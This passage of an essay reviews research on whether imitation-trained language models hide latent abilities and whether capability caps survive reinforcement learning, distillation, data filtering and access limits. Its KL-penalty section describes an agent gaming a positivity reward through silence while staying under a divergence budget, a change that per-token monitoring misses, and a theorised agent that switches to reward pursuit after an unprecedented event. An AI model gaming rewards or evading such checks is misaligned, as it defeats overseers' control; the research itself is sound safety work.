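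In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that included four of ProRL's authors, took at least 1,024 samples per question from the ProRL models and their starting model. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model did.

In one set of puzzles, models had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. The starting model solved 12% on its first try and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 tries, both solved every puzzle, which suggests that an existing ability had become reliable, although it would look new to a user with only one try. On three other kinds of task, including another set of colouring puzzles, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested, so some of what it gained may have been new.

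Even those cases don't prove that the starting model lacked the ability. If its chance of solving a question is s, the chance of seeing at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is one in 10,000, all 1,024 tries in a test would fail 90% of the time. The starting model was also not a pure imitator of humans, because its developers had trained it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had itself undergone reinforcement learning. ProRL is therefore only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning would do to a system that had learned from people alone.

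### Old steps in new combinations

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create complex skills by improving the simple steps they consist of. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a billion tries. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model completes the solution 74% of the time. Sampling from the base model would almost never find that solution, even though the model could already do each step half the time.

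Whether such a skill counts as new depends partly on the definition. Developers would not have found it by drawing many samples or by slightly changing the prompt. But if perfecting the 30 steps takes little training compared with learning them from nothing, the skill was latent in the sense used so far, even though the base model practically never displayed it.

Experiments have produced different results on how readily models learn to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22 can answer 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned to combine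 balanced parts earlier than they learned to build long, lopsided chains, some of which remained difficult.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested mathematical skills separately and together. After training, models often scored above 69% on individual skills but in almost all cases couldn't combine them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

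*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that reinforcement learning can extend a model's habit of combining skills but can't start one. Some models were first shown examples of problems with two linked parts, and reinforcement learning then improved their performance on problems with three to five. Models that had never seen linked problems didn't improve, even though they had all the individual skills. The paper notes that an earlier study did find models learning to combine skills they already had, so this result may depend on the task.

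An imitator of human text has seen people combine skills in many ways, so it would usually have some tendency to combine them that further training could extend. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reinforcement learning worked best at the "edge of competence", on problems that the model could solve only sometimes. As a model improves, it begins to solve harder problems some of the time, and training can move on to those. Many such steps could take it far beyond the people it imitated, even if each step used only problems it could already sometimes solve.

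### A few decisive words

In the newest experiments, researchers examine which parts of an answer reinforcement learning changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the most likely next token under their base model and its retrained version at each step. When the two differed, they used the retrained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

The retrained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the base model wrote the rest. The combination solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on one try, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the retrained one. It recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The retrained model's tokens changed what the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

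This result fits the view that the base model already had most of the necessary skills, but it doesn't make the retrained model's contribution trivial. Most of the changes were ordinary choices of wording, though some made the model stop and check its work. The benefit came from choosing which word to write at which point. Inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a simple rule lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, and using the base model's own preferred token at the same places, after the same opening word, reached only 14.7%.

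The combination also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 tries, the base and retrained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the retrained model probably isn't. This weakens the case for using the retrained model's coverage to measure what training taught, as Yue and colleagues do. A model may learn useful new choices but solve no more problems over many tries because its answers have become too similar. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that the combination found reasoning the base model couldn't produce.

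On balance, these studies suggest that reinforcement learning on small open models has mostly made existing abilities reliable and, to a lesser extent, taught models to combine skills in new ways. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the others in these comparisons were much smaller. The conclusion may not hold at the leading laboratories, which train larger models for longer.

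### Telling release from new learning

Starting scores don't distinguish a latent ability from a missing one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that two models can fail a test equally badly, although one needs only a hint and the other needs a long course of instruction. They propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning:

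excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

If the model learns quickly, only the first few terms are large. Suppose two models start by guessing among four answers, with a log loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. If one improves fully after a single example, its terms add up to 1.9 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its terms add up to about 950 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but only the first behaves like a model that already had the ability.

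A single example can be enough because it may settle what the task is. A model that continues "What is 2 + 2?" might write "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and the model can already add. But a task with many unfamiliar facts or rules usually needs examples of each.

Experiments support the distinction between bringing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. *Bits That Count* reports that the first takes orders of magnitude less information than the second to reach a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments in the paper also linked these patterns to what the models already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters rather than bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly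 chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

Rapid improvement after a small amount of training can still be misleading. Donoway and colleagues warn that it may come from learning the required format, such as writing "The answer is" before a number. They recommend measuring the loss on the answer alone. Their measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if they use the same method.

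These tests could be used together on the imitator of the club chess player. If fine-tuning on a few dozen master games made it play like a master in every kind of position, that would be good evidence that the training released an ability it already had. The evidence would be stronger if the imitator had occasionally played that well before fine-tuning, and if a network with random parameters learned almost nothing from the same games. If the imitator needed a million games and improved slowly throughout, most of its skill would probably be new. Results between these extremes would be harder to classify, especially when training perfects many small steps at once.

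Nobody can supply the equivalent of the few dozen master games for an ability that no human has. Developers would have to use rewards instead, and how well reinforcement learning works depends on how often the imitator already gets something right. The number of training steps therefore reflects both how hard the ability was to find and how much the model had to learn.

### Mathematics in 2026

Systems that began as predictors of human text have gone beyond what mathematicians had achieved. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

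On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved a famous problem. According to Quanta Magazine, they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution develops a singularity. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed the result.

These results show what people can build from a text predictor, but not how much of the ability was latent in it. The leading models have had extensive reinforcement learning after learning to predict text, and OpenAI's result also involved a very large team of agents. A proof checker helps such a system much as the rules of Go helped AlphaGo, because it can reject failed attempts without a human judge. To find out how much ability was latent, the laboratories would have to test the base models on the same problems and measure how much each later stage of training added.

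## Can the cap be kept, and what does it cost?

Developers who want an imitator to stay at its demonstrator's level need a safeguard that withstands repeated sampling, search and further training. The most widely used one is a penalty for KL divergence, which they subtract from the reward during reinforcement learning. It lets a model improve but penalizes it for behaving differently from the base model. Cohen and colleagues summarize the idea as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and show why it can fail when the base model only approximates the person it imitates.

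### A small divergence in the wrong direction

If the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person, the penalty would rule out anything that person never does. The copy would give such actions zero probability, so an agent with any chance of taking them would have an infinite divergence from it. Some other measures, such as total variation distance, don't give this guarantee. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting this distance instead makes only reward-maximising actions more probable, even when the base model is perfect.

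A real base model is an imperfect imitator, so the direction in which divergence is measured matters. Training on log loss keeps the divergence from the person to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the person.

Suppose a chemist would never take a certain dangerous step, but her imitator gives it a probability of 1% because nothing in the record rules it out. The divergence from chemist to imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that takes the step 10% of the time has a divergence of only 0.14 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the chemist, because she never takes it.

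Cohen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better imitator would solve this. They consider an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that models the person, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward as effectively as it can. Nothing in the record distinguishes the two, because the event isn't in it. The second program starts with less weight only because it needs some extra code to recognise the event, plan and switch.

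If that code took 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a weight of about one in a million. An agent could then wait for the event and pursue the reward from then on, for a total penalty of at most 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. A real planning program would need far more than 20 bits, so the penalty would be larger. But it applies only once, however long the agent continues afterwards.

More training data barely helps. Simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but keep encountering road conditions that aren't in them.

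### A teacher who learned to say nothing

No real network is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on a language model. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a written conversation, and they trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were, which a small separate model scored from 0 to 1. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. The researchers built this limit into the network because the usual per-token penalty had either stopped the agent from learning or become negligible once it found a high reward.

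With 20 nats, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. Later silences used few, because Mixtral assigns high probability to more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

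A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model was trained on.

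The researchers also lengthened the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, which lowered the divergence per token. The silences didn't become rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. A developer who monitors only the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

The experiment covers one task and one base model, and the behaviour it produced, silence, was rude rather than dangerous. It also leaves part of the theory untested, since the theorem concerns plans that are simple because they maximise the reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show.

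### How much selection the penalty permits

For limiting ability, the penalty has a more basic weakness. Picking the best of n samples changes the distribution of answers by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

| Samples to choose from | Maximum divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Suppose an imitator solves a problem on 2% of its tries. If a checker can choose from 200 samples, the success rate rises to about 98%, and the resulting answers differ from the imitator's original distribution by a KL divergence of at most 4.3 nats. A limit of 10 nats per answer would allow as much selection as taking the best of nearly 60,000 samples, and even a limit of half a nat would let the success rate rise from 2% to about 27%. A penalty strict enough to hold the imitator at its original level would let reinforcement learning change it very little.

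Cohen and colleagues propose to repair the safety guarantee by replacing the base model with the 2021 imitator that asks for help. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent's divergence from the imitator is always at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the chemist's case, the true model gives the dangerous step a probability of zero, so the imitator does too.

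The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask a person, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of networks might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant models. They also expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" rather than cap the agent at human level, because an agent can outdo people by choosing better among the things people already do. The method would rule out actions that the demonstrator never attempts, which may matter more for safety than a limit on skill.

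### Rebuilding the network from its outputs

Another approach tries to remove the hidden ability itself. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates what a network does from what it could easily learn to do. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

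When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one recovered the language much faster. A third network, trained from random parameters on only the oracle's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern when the hidden skill was multiplication and division. So two networks can behave alike on the tested inputs and still differ greatly in latent capability, depending on how they were trained.

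Developers rarely have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary "unlearning" methods, which suppress a skill in an existing model but usually leave it easy to restore. They then trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh network regained the skill much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never encountered it. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had suppressed the skill poorly.

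Training a new network takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one with random noise and repairing it by distillation. More noise made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computing. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computing. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the method made dangerous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the average score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

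Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could add a suppression step at little extra cost. But distillation discards only what the new network doesn't need to reproduce the outputs. It can discard Korean from a model that writes English, because Korean doesn't help with that task. But when a model imitates the pupil who drops the carry, 70% of its answers are correct sums, so training a new network on those answers would encourage it to learn to add perfectly, just as training on the pupil's answers did for the original. The new network may even learn faster, because distillation usually passes on the full list of probabilities, with 0.7 beside the right answer every time. The objection to imitation concerns abilities that help to predict the demonstrator, and distillation would tend to preserve them.

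### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also keep the ability from forming. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. In the simplest version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

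O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance when the choices were hidden. The researchers saw no loss in these models on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

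The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. This is the best evidence so far that a limit can hold even when an outsider has full access to the network.

However, the filtered models could still answer questions about a scientific abstract when the researchers put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's internal processing of chosen topics, blocked this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for the filtered models' ability to use supplied information when a model stays on its developer's computers. The developer could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users and give everyone else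 the filtered model alone.

Filtering is likely to be much less effective against a skill that a model can rebuild from other knowledge. If a developer removed all material on cyberattacks but kept everything else about programming, a capable model might still discover how to break software, as a person who knows how software works can. By contrast, few people could deduce the contents of a virology paper.

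Superhuman ability is more like hacking than virology in that there are no specific documents to delete, because nothing humans have written contains it. Removing every master game from a chess imitator's training data would take away its examples of brilliant play, but it could still learn from club players' games which moves tend to win.

### Smaller networks and restricted access

Developers could instead keep the network small, so that it has no spare capacity for abilities beyond those of the people it imitates. But no single size corresponds to human level. GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but wrote less coherently, so a network can be better than people at one task and worse at another. A network too small to surpass anyone at anything would probably be of little use.

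Restricting access limits how outsiders can elicit a hidden ability, but doesn't remove the ability. If the parameters stay on the developer's computers, outsiders can't fine-tune them, and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and limit how many samples each customer draws. Once the developer publishes the parameters, nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so the protection may be brief unless other developers are equally careful. Restricting access also doesn't prevent the developer from retraining the network.

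None of this work has capped a model's general ability. Lee and colleagues removed a language, some arithmetic, and knowledge of biological and cyber threats, and O'Brien and colleagues removed one part of biology. The KL penalty applies to everything a model writes, but Cohen and colleagues tested only whether it preserved human-like behaviour in one kind of conversation. They did not test whether it held the model's skill at a human level.

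### An imitator that can't keep learning

Keeping the cap may also mean giving up continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, as people do. The paper says that most current AI systems inherently lack this ability. A language model, for example, normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this is a fatal weakness in plans that rely on imitation.

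Byrnes made this argument in 2025 to Cole Wyeth, who had proposed an alignment plan that depended on pure imitation being safe. Byrnes agreed that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it can capture how a person comes to understand a new subject over weeks and months. He therefore thought imitators would lack much of what makes people useful. Developers could add a separate learning system to compensate, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, so the safety case for pure imitation would no longer apply to it. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from players who are kind to the ghosts. If the program then keeps improving by maximising its score, it soon stops being kind.

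Wyeth replied that he didn't want to add a second goal. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must also learn, and in the same way. He admitted that current methods aren't faithful enough for his plan and that the plan would have a downside. But he thought that any dangerous AI would need to cope with unfamiliar situations and learn continually, and he saw no reason why imitators should lag far behind once somebody worked out how to do this. Byrnes answered that the solution might work only for systems with other training goals. For example, if no human had ever played Go, nobody could build a Go program by imitation, but a program could still master the game by playing against itself.

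Byrnes imagined training the chess program AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then training another network on a record of its whole improvement. He asked whether the second network, with its parameters frozen, could continue the process and reach 3500. Wyeth agreed that this was impossible for present methods, but he expected future imitators to manage it if they could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Gwern Branwen suggested that a language model could write out board positions, look ahead and correct its own estimates, all as text. His scheme also updated the model's parameters along the way, so it doesn't show that a frozen network could do the same.

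*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument. An imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the one that learns as its demonstrator does, but training a transformer can only find the network with fixed weights that comes closest. That network must then use temporary calculations to reproduce what the demonstrator achieves through millions of lasting changes. Byrnes thinks it could imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

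Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model couldn't extend the subject, because each idea depends on several others and the model would have to work through all of them again for every token. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to this set-up, and they answered questions when given an abstract. But the researchers had designed those questions to be trivial for any non-expert who had the abstract, so the result is little evidence about whether a model could build on a new field.

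One commenter replied that a model can write down what it works out at one step and read it at the next, and that training could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes thinks such notes would be no more use to the model than the textbooks. Another commenter argued that the limit comes from transformers, which perform only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, rather than from imitation itself. This correction is fair, and a different architecture could weaken the objection. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the matter, because they came from systems trained with extensive reinforcement learning.

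Both views are a problem for anyone who wants to cap an AI's capability and still have it be useful. If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator does worse than the human it imitates at the open-ended work people most want advanced AI for. If Wyeth is right, a faithful imitator keeps learning after training ends, and its limit is whatever that human could have learned in the time available. On a fast computer, that could be far more than any person learns in a lifetime.

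### A million copies of Joe

Byrnes asked why Wyeth would need a more elaborate plan. If developers could imitate Joe, including his ability to learn, they could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. That would provide 100 million years of human labour per calendar year.

Wyeth answered that nobody has lived for a thousand years, so nobody knows what a faithful imitation of Joe would do after that long. At a hundred times human speed, a copy would reach that age in ten years. Shorter runs in parallel would avoid the problem but accomplish less. He also wanted a plan that could eventually go beyond human ability.

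A workforce like this is capped in the sense that no copy can do anything Joe couldn't do with enough time. The cap helps when a task requires insight that ordinary effort can't provide, but it helps little when effort is enough, as in searching software for flaws or running many small frauds. Limits defined by human working time are also reached quickly. Copies running at a hundred times human speed would reach Hubinger and colleagues' five-year limit in 18 days.

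With so many copies, safety depends heavily on what the demonstrator would want. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one critic guessed that at least a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they had the chance. A defender replied that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would restrain one another. This is plausible for copies of many people working for many owners, but a million copies of one person would share that person's weaknesses and might all give in to the same temptation.

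An operator can at least measure and limit the number of copies, their speed and the length of each run, which is not true of a hidden ability. But these limits apply to how computers are used, and imitation training does nothing to enforce them.

### Whether developers would accept the limit

Developers have so far accepted restrictions that require them to give up little. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading companies that say they filter their training data for harmful content, though none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Their experiment suggests that removing a narrow topic from the data need not make a model less useful on other topics.

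Pure imitation would sacrifice much more capability, because it rules out reinforcement learning. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning nearly tripled the share of new mathematics problems that a small model solved in a single try, and the leading laboratories train far larger models for longer. Sampling more answers to each question could recover some of the difference, but it makes every final answer more expensive and works best where a computer can check the results. If only one company accepted the limit, it would probably lose customers to its competitors, which is why Cohen's original proposal needed every serious laboratory to take part.

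Cohen and Hutter want strict rules for agents that plan over the long term and lighter ones for imitators. If the difference were large enough, companies would have a commercial reason to prefer imitators. The distinction is also practical, because an inspector could check the developer's records to see how a system was trained, without having to measure any hidden abilities the network might have.

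But a developer can easily turn an imitator into a planning agent with further training, and Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that a KL penalty shouldn't be enough to keep such an agent in the lighter category. Regulators would also have to decide how to classify a system trained only to imitate text that planning agents wrote. And the lighter treatment would have to end as soon as anybody retrained the imitator for reward, but regulators could hardly enforce that once a company had published the parameters.
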